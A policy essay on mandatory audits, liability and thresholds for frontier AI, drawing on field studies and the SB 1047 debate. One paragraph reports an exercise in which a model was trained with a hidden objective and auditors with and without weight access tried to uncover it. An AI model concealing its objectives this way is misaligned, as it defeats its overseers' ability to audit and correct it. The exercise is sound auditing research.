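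Inspectors chosen and paid by those they inspect have a poor record. Car owners who can choose where to have their cars' emissions tested favour lenient garages, so garages compete to be lenient. In a randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the firms they inspected. AI auditing has the same weakness. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), little or nothing prevents auditors from making their audits as easy to pass as possible to win clients.

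One safeguard is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from any one client. Limits in other professions are typically 10% or 15%. An auditor would need at least ten clients to meet a 10% limit. There may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire the same firm, so the auditor would have to find other work or the limit would have to be looser. Requiring auditors to rotate between clients could also help, but the evidence is mixed because a new auditor knows less about the company.

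Insurers, a regulator-run fund, or an industry levy could pay for audits instead. An insurer would want an accurate report because it loses money if the auditor misses something. That incentive is weakest for catastrophes too large for any policy to cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* called for progress towards new payment models by the end of 2026 but did not choose one, because there is little evidence on which works best. Anthropic's suggestion of a common fund managed by the state is close to what many of these scholars prefer.

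Critics who expect auditors to be captured by their clients mostly object to companies choosing and paying their own auditors. A company that cites these critics to oppose mandatory audits should be willing to accept an auditor it neither chooses nor pays.

Auditors may also soften a report because they fear a lawsuit. A developer whose share price fell after an unfavorable audit might sue, and that risk might lead small audit firms to refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports legal protection for auditors who follow best practice and disclose problems responsibly, but not blanket immunity. With blanket immunity, both the developer and the auditor might avoid liability after an accident, because the developer could point to the audit and the auditor would be legally protected.

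### Who sees the report, and what a failure triggers

An audit can be independent and thorough and still change nothing if nobody outside the company learns the result. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read its audit. Raji and colleagues propose entering every audit in a register and making summaries available to the public or to vetted readers. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

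Both would keep some details secret, because a full report might help attackers or reveal the tests to developers. They differ over how much control the company keeps. With a register, a regulator could see if three developers had the same weakness, and no company could hide a bad report. The American accounting regulator takes a middle course. It does not publish certain faults it finds in an audit firm if the firm corrects them within 12 months.

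Neither paper settles what the law should do to a company that fails an audit. In the 2026 proposal, a developer can fix problems before the results come out, and its certificate is downgraded if the system changes significantly. If it refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse conclusion. A statute would also have to choose among publicity, a fine, a deadline for repairs and a ban on release.

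If the penalties include a ban on release, the audit becomes a licence in practice, and the objections to licensing apply to it. An expert who accepts compulsory audits but opposes licensing could consistently reject the ban, and so could a company that accepted the milder penalties. This disagreement would remain even if the tests were perfect, because it concerns who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

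### Whether a bad audit is worse than none

The most serious objection is that a weak audit makes people trust a dangerous system. Scholars call this "audit washing". New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites research suggesting that an audit can satisfy the law while assessing bias only partially. The paper makes a similar argument about standards for software that interprets DNA evidence. A standard can add to the problem if auditors can comply with it without achieving its creators' aims. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes how audits in finance can also become "ceremonial" when the organisation's internal procedures turn an outside check into a ritual.

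The harm comes from people overestimating a weak audit. Suppose one developer in five has a serious safety flaw, and an audit catches 30% of the flawed ones and passes all the others. After a pass, the chance of a flaw falls from 20% to about 15%, which is a small but real gain. If customers believe the audit catches 90% of flaws, they will put the chance at about 2.4% and may use the model for work they would not otherwise have trusted it with.

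Stating the level of assurance on each report is meant to solve this. A level 1 report would say, for example, that auditors found no evidence of a certain ability in three weeks of testing. Insurers and government buyers would probably read that carefully, but the public might not. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) warns that the public expects an AI service to be completely safe, while the auditor may have confirmed only that the company's internal controls work. Financial auditors have faced a similar problem for years, because many people think an audit guarantees that there is no fraud.

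Part of this objection is about timing, and better tests would remove it. But the public could remain overconfident however much the tests improve, so someone worried mainly about that might reasonably oppose even a well-designed mandate. They should also object to voluntary audits that companies advertise, which can mislead the public in the same way.

False assurance does the most damage when the law relies on the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a broad shield from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. It describes the case for a shield as strongest when users knowingly misuse a model and the developer could not plausibly have stopped them even by following best practice. A company that offers to accept audits in exchange for broad protection from lawsuits can find plenty of scholarly support for the audits, but the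 paper supports at most a much narrower protection.

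## What trials and field studies show about these instruments

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. If a good trial shows that auditors lie when their clients choose and pay them, anyone who still favours that arrangement needs a reason to discount the trial. When nobody has tested a design choice, well-informed people can disagree about it in good faith, and a company's objection is easier to believe.

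Frontier AI laws are too new to have much of a record, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in Gujarat, India, have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they choose and pay. The rules looked strict. For example, the state recertified auditors every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with the state regulator, covering 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

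The researchers changed four things for a randomly chosen half of the plants. They assigned auditors at random. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) that covered the cost of the work. Plants in the comparison group reported paying about 24,000 rupees. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings.

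In the comparison group, which kept the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

The new system cut those false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining it.

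About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut back. But the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, and the average depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The plants had good reason to care about an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one in ten of them in the year before the study.

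The four changes were introduced together, so the trial can't show what central payment would do by itself, although people who write about AI audits cite it as evidence for paying auditors from a common pool. Duflo and colleagues doubted that central payment would work alone, since plants could still choose a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The common fund that Anthropic suggested to California would resemble the Gujarat system only if developers did not choose their evaluators and somebody rechecked the evaluators' work.

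The Gujarat trial is better evidence about auditors' honesty than about their skill. The auditors could have measured the pollution accurately, and many apparently did not. An honest AI evaluator may still miss a dangerous capability, and changing who pays the evaluator would not fix that. AI evaluations are also harder to recheck. Two technicians who sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers, but two teams that test a model's hacking ability may get different results because one team is better at testing.

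There are also far fewer AI developers than factories. If five developers were each audited yearly, rechecking 20% of the audits would mean rechecking one, so a regulator might as well recheck all five. That would cost $1.5 million to $3 million a year at the estimated price of a light audit. Randomly assigning auditors would make little difference if only two or three firms could do the audits.

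Duflo and colleagues warned that their findings might not apply to other sectors. Even so, a developer that wants to choose and pay its own evaluators should explain why those evaluators would resist pressure that Gujarat's auditors gave in to. Professional rules are not a sufficient explanation, because Gujarat had them too.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City has applied since July 2023, shows that the effect of an audit mandate depends heavily on how it is drafted. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results online and tell applicants about the tool.

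For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or "substantially" assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers called this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one. They drew their sample mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so compliance may differ elsewhere in the job market.

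The published audits were also suspiciously favourable. Each reports impact ratios, which divide the rate at which a tool selects people from one group by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios were that low.

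Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This could be rational, because posting a low ratio could help somebody sue the employer for discrimination, even though Local Law 144 sets no minimum, while the fine for not posting is at most $547,500 a year.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier count of nine low ratios in 386, because each report contains many ratios. The reports in *Null Compliance* averaged about 30, so if low ratios had occurred at random at that rate, about half the reports would have contained at least one.

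The audits were often poor even when they complied with the law. Race or sex data was missing for some applicants in 83% of them, and at least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination. But the team published its data and code, so others can check the results.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17, according to the vendor blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The agency had also received only two complaints in two years, which isn't surprising, since applicants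 who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain. The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells the audits the law requires.

Some of these failures would be easy to avoid with frontier developers, who are few enough that a regulator can write to each one. A threshold based on compute or spending would also stop a company from deciding for itself whether the law applied. New York's experience therefore supports using a crude number that outsiders can check, even if it measures danger badly.

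Other failures would carry over to AI. A developer might hide a bad audit to avoid lawsuits, just as an employer might. A regulator that waited for complaints would receive few, because people outside a company would rarely know that it had skipped a check on an internal model.

None of this shows whether audits reduce discrimination, and *Null Compliance* concluded that too little information was public for researchers to tell. A company could fairly cite New York's law against a bill with the same loose scope and weak enforcement, but not as proof that mandatory audits fail.

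### Drug approval

Approval regulation has a longer record, mostly in medicine, than audits of algorithms. In 1962 Congress began requiring proof that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half after the change, and he found little sign that the drugs still reaching them were better. His critics replied that the decline had started earlier and had also happened in other countries, so the law may explain only part of it.

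Drug approval got faster after 1992, when the FDA began charging drug companies fees, hiring more reviewers and accepting deadlines for its decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later found to be unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

Deadlines also seem to have reduced safety. Daniel Carpenter, whose doubts about an FDA for AI appear above, reported with two colleagues in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems. FDA staff disputed some of the data. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues found a similar pattern among 222 drugs and biological treatments approved between 2001 and 2010. Approval didn't catch every safety problem, since about a third of the 222 later had a serious safety event, such as a withdrawal or a new warning.

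An approval system can also force companies to hand over evidence they would rather keep private. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's results for 74 antidepressant trials with the results published in medical journals. The FDA had judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of those in the journals appeared positive, because companies and researchers had left many disappointing trials unpublished or presented them as successes. Employers in New York had a similar motive to hide bad audits, but no agency was entitled to see them all.

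The life-year estimates do not transfer to AI. Researchers could make them because hundreds of drugs treat known diseases in patients whom doctors can follow for years. Frontier developers release far fewer models, and nobody can count the people who would die because a model arrived three months late.

The findings on deadlines and disclosure are more useful. Short deadlines would help an AI licence survive a constitutional challenge, but they might also lead officials to approve models before they finish examining them. Evidence from medicine could support either companies that want quick decisions or their critics, since speed has had benefits but some drugs approved in a hurry have had problems. Disclosure is less contested, because the antidepressant study gives a clear reason to require all of a developer's test results, not just the ones it selects. But AI tests lack the standard format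 of a drug trial, so a regulator might struggle to know whether it had received everything.

Even *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours approval regulation for frontier AI, lists steps that governments should seriously pursue before applying it. A company that says these steps haven't been taken has support from both sides of the debate over approval regulation, unless it also opposes the steps.

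### Liability and precaution

The best evidence on whether liability changes precautions again comes from pollution. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied what happened when American parent companies became less likely to pay for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Some federal appeals courts had been more willing than others to hold parents responsible. The Supreme Court rejected the tougher approach in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), which gave parents more protection in the regions where courts had used it and changed little elsewhere.

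Akey and Appel compared how emissions changed in areas where the law changed and in areas where it stayed the same. If emissions had risen by 9% in the first group and 2% in the second, for example, the estimated effect would have been about 7 percentage points. This method removes nationwide trends, as long as emissions in both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

Greater liability protection for parent companies led to a 5% to 9% rise in toxic emissions by their subsidiaries. The plants invested less in pollution control and did not seem to be producing more. Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, a commentary on an earlier version of the study, put the fall in one kind of abatement at 15% to 17%. The rise in emissions came mainly from financially weaker subsidiaries, according to Akey and Appel's conference slides. That fits Shavell's argument that companies take too little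 care when they could not pay for the harm they cause.

This finding is relevant to AI because who pays for harm matters in any industry. A developer might put a risky model into a thinly funded subsidiary. The 67 largest American chemical groups tend to keep their most polluting sites several layers below the parent company, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, though this doesn't prove they do so to escape liability. A developer that says a legal shield wouldn't affect its precautions would have to explain why it differs from these companies.

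The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI. Chemical plants knew what equipment would reduce their emissions, while AI developers may not know which precautions work. The weak subsidiaries also differ from a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which could pay for most accidents and would behave like them only when facing a catastrophe. The study doesn't compare strict liability with negligence, so it can't settle the disagreement between Weil and Ramakrishnan.

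### Capped liability in nuclear power

Under the Price-Anderson Act, each American nuclear site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The operator owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide what else to do for the victims.

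The cap has never come into play. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst at an American commercial reactor, led to insurance payments of about $71 million. Economists have instead estimated what the cap is worth to operators. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor under the current rules. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected the calculation and got about $2.3 million. The value depends on how likely very large accidents are, and too few have happened to measure that well.

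A liability cap worth $2 million a year might have little influence on safety spending, while one worth $22 million might have more. Researchers can't easily test this by comparing reactors, because all American commercial reactors have the same cap and the same federal regulator, which licenses and inspects them regardless of what their operators would owe after an accident.

Japan is a contrasting case, though only one. Its law set no limit on what a nuclear operator could owe, yet the Fukushima disaster happened in 2011, and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, needed government support to compensate victims. Unlimited liability had less effect in practice than the law implied, as supporters of a cap on AI liability would expect. But this doesn't show that a cap is harmless, since Tokyo Electric might have been even less careful with one.

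The American pool spreads $16 billion over about 95 reactors, which is a moderate risk for each. If an AI version spread the same sum over five developers, each one's share would be $3.2 billion. The developers would then have a strong reason to watch each other's safety practices, but the pool would still cover only a tiny fraction of the damage from a catastrophe that cost trillions of dollars.

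### Which design points have evidence

The table lists the design points on which these studies bear most directly.

| Design point | Best evidence | Main doubt about frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whether developers choose and pay their auditors | Randomised trial by Duflo and colleagues | It tested honesty, while AI auditors may also lack reliable tests |
| Whether companies decide if a law covers them | Searches for published audits in *Null Compliance* and by Gerchick and colleagues | A few developers are easier to watch than thousands of employers |
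| Whether a regulator sees every test result | Turner and colleagues' comparison of FDA files with journals | AI tests have no standard form |
| How fast a regulator must decide | Studies of FDA deadlines | They compare hundreds of drugs, and there are few frontier models |
| Whether owners are shielded from liability | Court-ruling study by Akey and Appel | The effect came mainly from financially weak firms |

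There is less evidence on how much access auditors need. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had only black-box access, failed. This supports giving auditors deeper access, but it is one exercise, run by a developer, and only one team had restricted access.

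These studies offer no comparable evidence on several of the most disputed design points. They don't show whether a compute threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 operations, whether auditors should visit every four months or every year, or whether strict liability would make models safer or just more cautious. Weil's proposed damages for near-misses are also untested. The studies therefore neither support nor contradict a company that objects to one of these points.

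Some of these gaps would be fairly cheap to close. To check a compute threshold, a regulator could test a random sample of the exempt models below it. If it tested 60 and found no dangerous ones, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the exempt models were dangerous, assuming its tests worked. Liability rules are harder to study, because courts may take years to decide a case and data from a catastrophe would come only after people had been harmed.

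## Positions taken on real bills and public consultations

Legislators have had to choose thresholds, audit rules and liability standards without waiting for this kind of evidence, and experts and companies then had to decide whether to support their bills. The fullest record of those positions is on SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It combined a compute threshold with yearly audits and liability. Developers, professors, investors and members of Congress wrote letters about it before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

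### The terms of SB 1047

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the operations threshold every year, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation.

Because of the cost test, a model would have had to be larger to be covered as computation got cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that a dollar buys twice as much computation every 2.1 years. At that rate, $100 million would buy nearly twice as much after two years, so a model would have to be nearly twice as large to count. The agency could have lowered the number of operations to cover smaller models, but any model that cost less than $100 million would still have been exempt.

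Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down and write what the bill called a safety and security protocol. The developer could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill did not create a licensing system, because no official had to approve the release.

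From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. They would therefore have chosen and paid their own auditors, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The auditor would have had access to unredacted documents, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the audit report.

The state's Attorney General would have enforced the bill in court, and victims could still have sued under existing law. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. A developer that had spent $200 million on compute would have faced at most $20 million for a first violation. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, or asked a judge for an order before any harm occurred. Developers would have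 had to take "reasonable care", a standard close to negligence, and courts would have judged this partly by the quality of their safety plan and how it compared with those of similar developers.

### Who signed for and against the bill

In August 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation". The four professors recommended the bill partly because it had no licence and no strict liability. They did not necessarily oppose either instrument, and Hinton has since called for an approval process like the one for drugs.

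A longer letter came from about 80 academics, nearly half of them PhD students. Russell, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, said they held differing views about the bill and the risks but all wanted Newsom to sign it. The signatories included Stephen Casper and Noam Kolt, who had argued that auditors need more than black-box access. The group rejected the argument that the science should mature before the law requires any tests, because leading developers had already promised to run such tests voluntarily. They also answered critics who wanted liability to fall only on whoever applies a model to a task, by asking what the "application" is when a criminal uses a model to cause a disaster.

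The best-known academic opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. In an opinion article for Fortune, Li (2024) argued that developers cannot predict every use of a model and should not be liable for misuse by others. She called the threshold arbitrary and feared it would cover universities if public funding for academic AI grew. She also thought the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else could switch off.

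The final text doesn't support that last fear, because it required developers to be able to shut down only the models and copies they controlled, which would exclude a copy a student had downloaded. Bengio (2024) pointed this out nine days after Li's article, in a reply that Wiener's office helped to arrange. Li had a better point about liability, since a developer could not have known exactly what a court would consider reasonable care.

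The bill's opponents also circulated a letter calling for a veto, Stoica, Gonzalez and colleagues' *Open Letter* (2024). It had 228 signatures, though at least four people appear twice. Ten signatories listed a university teaching post, and most of the others were founders, executives, engineers or investors. The letter lists only the professors' universities, which leaves out some company ties.

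| Academic | Position | Known company ties at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, Montreal | For | None listed |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Toronto | For | Had left Google in 2023 |
| Lawrence Lessig, Harvard | For | None listed, though he had represented OpenAI employees who raised safety concerns, without pay |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | For | None listed |
| Fei-Fei Li, Stanford | Against | Co-founder of World Labs, an AI start-up |
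| Ion Stoica, Berkeley | Against | Co-founder of Databricks, which had released an open model |
| Matei Zaharia, Berkeley | Against | Co-founder of Databricks |
| Yann LeCun, New York University | Against | Chief AI scientist at Meta, which released open models |
| Surya Ganguli, Stanford | Against | None listed |

Li doesn't meet the definition of an independent expert. Her company, World Labs, had raised $230 million, as Fortune (2024) reported after the veto, so training a single covered model would have used more than two fifths of its money. According to Lovely's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was one of its investors. Four days before Li's article appeared, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had told Wiener that his bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". The resemblance between the firm's objections and Li's doesn't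 show that she was repeating its view, but it would be a mistake to count them as separate outside objections.

Ganguli and Joseph Gonzalez, another Berkeley professor, left comments about open models on the veto letter. Ganguli wanted the state to regulate how people use AI and warned against making people afraid to release open models. Gonzalez said the bill would kill open-source development, including research on safety. Professors who rely on open models for research have their own interest in keeping them available, even if they own no shares.

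Some organisations objected to particular clauses and liked others. Mozilla wrote a joint letter with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which both depend on open models. The three organisations expressed concern about the bill's effect on open source but praised its plan for a public computing cluster (Mozilla, 2024). A count of positions for and against the bill would miss that distinction.

### What Anthropic asked for

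In July 2024, Anthropic took a "support if amended" position on the bill, listing the changes it wanted and promising its support if legislators made all of them (Anthropic, 2024). Its main objection was to enforcement before any harm had occurred. That version of the bill would have let the state set standards for safety plans and sue companies that fell short, although nobody yet knew which practices worked. As evidence, the company noted that its leaders had spent months writing a safety policy and then found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

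Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish a safety plan but letting them choose its contents. The state would punish only dishonesty, failure to carry out the plan, and imminent catastrophic risks. If defects in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a customer or criminal was also responsible. Anthropic accepted the threshold.

Wiener amended the bill in August and said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Legislators removed a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division and a rule on uniform prices that was unrelated to safety. They also told courts to consider the quality of the safety plan, as Anthropic had asked. But the final text kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days. It also kept the requirement that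 cloud companies check large customers, and whistleblower protections that covered contractors.

Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It still worried that auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", which might distract them from the most important safety questions. It also worried that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm occurred.

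A sincere critic would publish conditions and then become more favourable when legislators met some of them. But a company that only wanted a cheaper law could do the same as a bargaining tactic, and most of Anthropic's proposed changes would have saved it money. The liability proposal is better evidence of sincerity, because it would have made Anthropic more clearly responsible for catastrophes that other people helped to cause. Still, it was a fairly safe offer, because catastrophes are rare and a developer cannot pay more than it owns.

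### What OpenAI asked for

On the day Anthropic sent Newsom its second letter, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill outright, mainly because, it said, Congress should regulate frontier models, not the states. It argued that risks such as biological weapons affect national security and that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them. It also warned that engineers and companies might leave California.

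In its letter, OpenAI did not object to the threshold, the audits or the liability rules. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, although OpenAI did object to the role of the Attorney General and to a new state board, on the grounds that they belonged to a state rather than because of what they would do.

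Many supporters agreed that federal rules would be better. Bengio preferred them too, but he thought Congress was gridlocked, and Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time. They therefore disagreed with OpenAI mainly about what Congress would do. More than two years later, Congress was still debating how to regulate frontier models.

Some employees disagreed with their companies. In September 2024, staff at leading AI firms signed a statement that it was "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signatories included xAI's head of legal. Lukasz Kaiser of OpenAI, by contrast, signed the veto letter.

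### The objections clause by clause

OpenAI said it was joining "other AI labs, developers, experts" and members of Congress in opposing the bill. That gives the impression that they shared an objection. The table compares what each side said about the main clauses.

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | People outside the two companies | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million | Accepted it, and wanted the state to be able to raise it | No objection | Li called it arbitrary and did not offer another | No |
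| Enforcing safety standards before harm | Objected because best practices were unknown, and offered liability after a catastrophe | Objected to state enforcement, and wanted federal rules | Democrats on a House committee also thought the standards were underdeveloped | Objection and reason match Anthropic's |
| Yearly outside audits | Worried about unclear criteria | No objection | Li did not mention them | No |
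| Liability when others misuse a model | Wanted it if a poor safety plan contributed | No objection | Li objected because developers cannot foresee every use | No, Li and Anthropic disagreed |
| Ability to shut a model down | Did not ask to remove it | No objection | Li objected on behalf of open-source developers | No |
| New state oversight body | Wanted to abolish it, and let an existing agency adjust the threshold | Wanted federal agencies instead | Bengio also preferred federal rules but supported the bill | Preference matches OpenAI's, but not the conclusion |
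| Whistleblower protection | Wanted to narrow it | No objection | Bengio and colleagues strongly endorsed it in their letter | No, they disagreed with Anthropic |

No company and outside critic made the same objection to a clause for the same reason and proposed the same alternative. The academics who opposed SB 1047 worried mostly about open models, Anthropic about premature standards, and OpenAI about which government was in charge. A company that cited Li or the ten academics on the veto letter would show that other people disliked the bill, but not that they shared the company's reasons.

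The closest match to Anthropic's reasoning came from politicians. In August 2024, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that the amended bill still had "substantial problems" and, like Anthropic, considered the standards and tests for AI safety underdeveloped. Researchers such as Guha and colleagues had raised a similar difficulty about licensing. Anthropic's reason therefore had some independent support, although those researchers were less worried than Anthropic about catastrophe.

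OpenAI's letter is weak evidence of what the company did not object to, since it may have raised other objections in private. Critics also wrote about different versions of the bill. Li's article appeared before the August amendments, so she might have changed her mind about some of her criticisms.

Other critics looked at narrower details. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* argued that nobody could reliably work out the average market price of computing, which determined whether a model cost $100 million. The final text partly answered this by letting the developer make a reasonable assessment. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who was also representing Meta in a copyright case, accepted that legislators had reduced the harm to open-source developers. But he still expected compliance to be "a significant burden", in an interview published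 as Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*

A coalition letter published by NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, objected more fundamentally that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse (NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024)). No amendment to a threshold or an audit clause would have resolved that objection.

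Newsom's reasons for the veto were closer to those of Li and NetChoice than to OpenAI's or Anthropic's. According to Fortune, he said the bill was too broad and wanted a future law to focus on AI in high-risk settings. He set up a task force to propose new safeguards and appointed Li to lead it. A rule that covered only AI in use would miss some dangers that arise earlier, such as the Hugging Face hack, which happened during a test.

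### The bills that followed

The next California bill, SB 53, kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations and its duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but dropped the yearly audits and the liability provisions. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic endorsed it and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fits its August 2024 argument that the state should enforce honesty and leave the content of safety plans to companies. It is harder to reconcile with the company's warning, in the same argument, that with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. Anthropic also wanted "harder incentives", such as stronger liability for catastrophes. SB 53 allows fines for developers that break their own frameworks but doesn't require those frameworks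 to be demanding. Anthropic may have accepted a weaker law because it was the only one available, as many academics do when they sign letters. But its 2024 letter remains a good argument for going further than SB 53.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a similar law, in December 2025. Hinton and Bengio had supported the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support when she signed it, though both companies still wanted a federal law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, whereas SB 53 generally allows 15 days. Anthropic had objected to a 72-hour deadline in SB 1047, so its support for RAISE suggests that this objection was a preference rather than a reason to reject a bill.

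Illinois brought back yearly audits with SB 315 in July 2026. The auditors check whether a developer follows its own framework, so they don't have to decide what "reasonable care" means. That avoids the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic in 2024.

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both backing two more California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced, AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct. These requirements addressed the quality of auditors and would not have required any developer to hire one.

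SB 813 began as a voluntary scheme. In its April 2025 version, the Attorney General would accredit private organisations to write safety standards, and developers who joined would receive some legal protection, much as in Dean Ball's proposal. In a letter published by Fathom (2025), a non-profit that co-sponsored the bill, 21 signatories called SB 813 the best-designed model yet, though they said they might disagree about what else the law should do.

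At least seven of the 21 had also signed the longer letter for SB 1047, including Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell. Within eight months, these four professors backed a compulsory audit with no protection from lawsuits, then a voluntary scheme that offered it. It seems more likely that they supported whichever improvement they thought could pass than that they changed their minds. Their signatures are not evidence that they prefer voluntary audits. Legislators later changed SB 813, so the signatures are not evidence of support for the final version either.

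The less demanding proposals of 2025 also attracted some people who had opposed SB 1047, according to *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. We would expect this if they had objected to compulsory rules, though a weaker bill also gives everyone less to object to.

OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with the reason it gave in 2024. If states lack the expertise to handle national security risks, they presumably still lacked it in August 2026, when the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI could reply that Congress had failed to act and that the Hugging Face attack had made the problem urgent. That is plausible, but OpenAI would then be accepting the argument that Bengio and Anthropic made in 2024.

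### Evidence in federal consultations

People also take public positions on federal rules, since agencies usually invite comments from anyone before making one. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related dockets, which are an agency's files on a proposed rule or a request for information. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, and tested it against documents they had labelled by hand.

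Businesses cited less evidence than universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations. In comments of typical length, a business cited about four sources, while a civil society group cited about nine and a university nearly ten. Businesses relied mostly on websites, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

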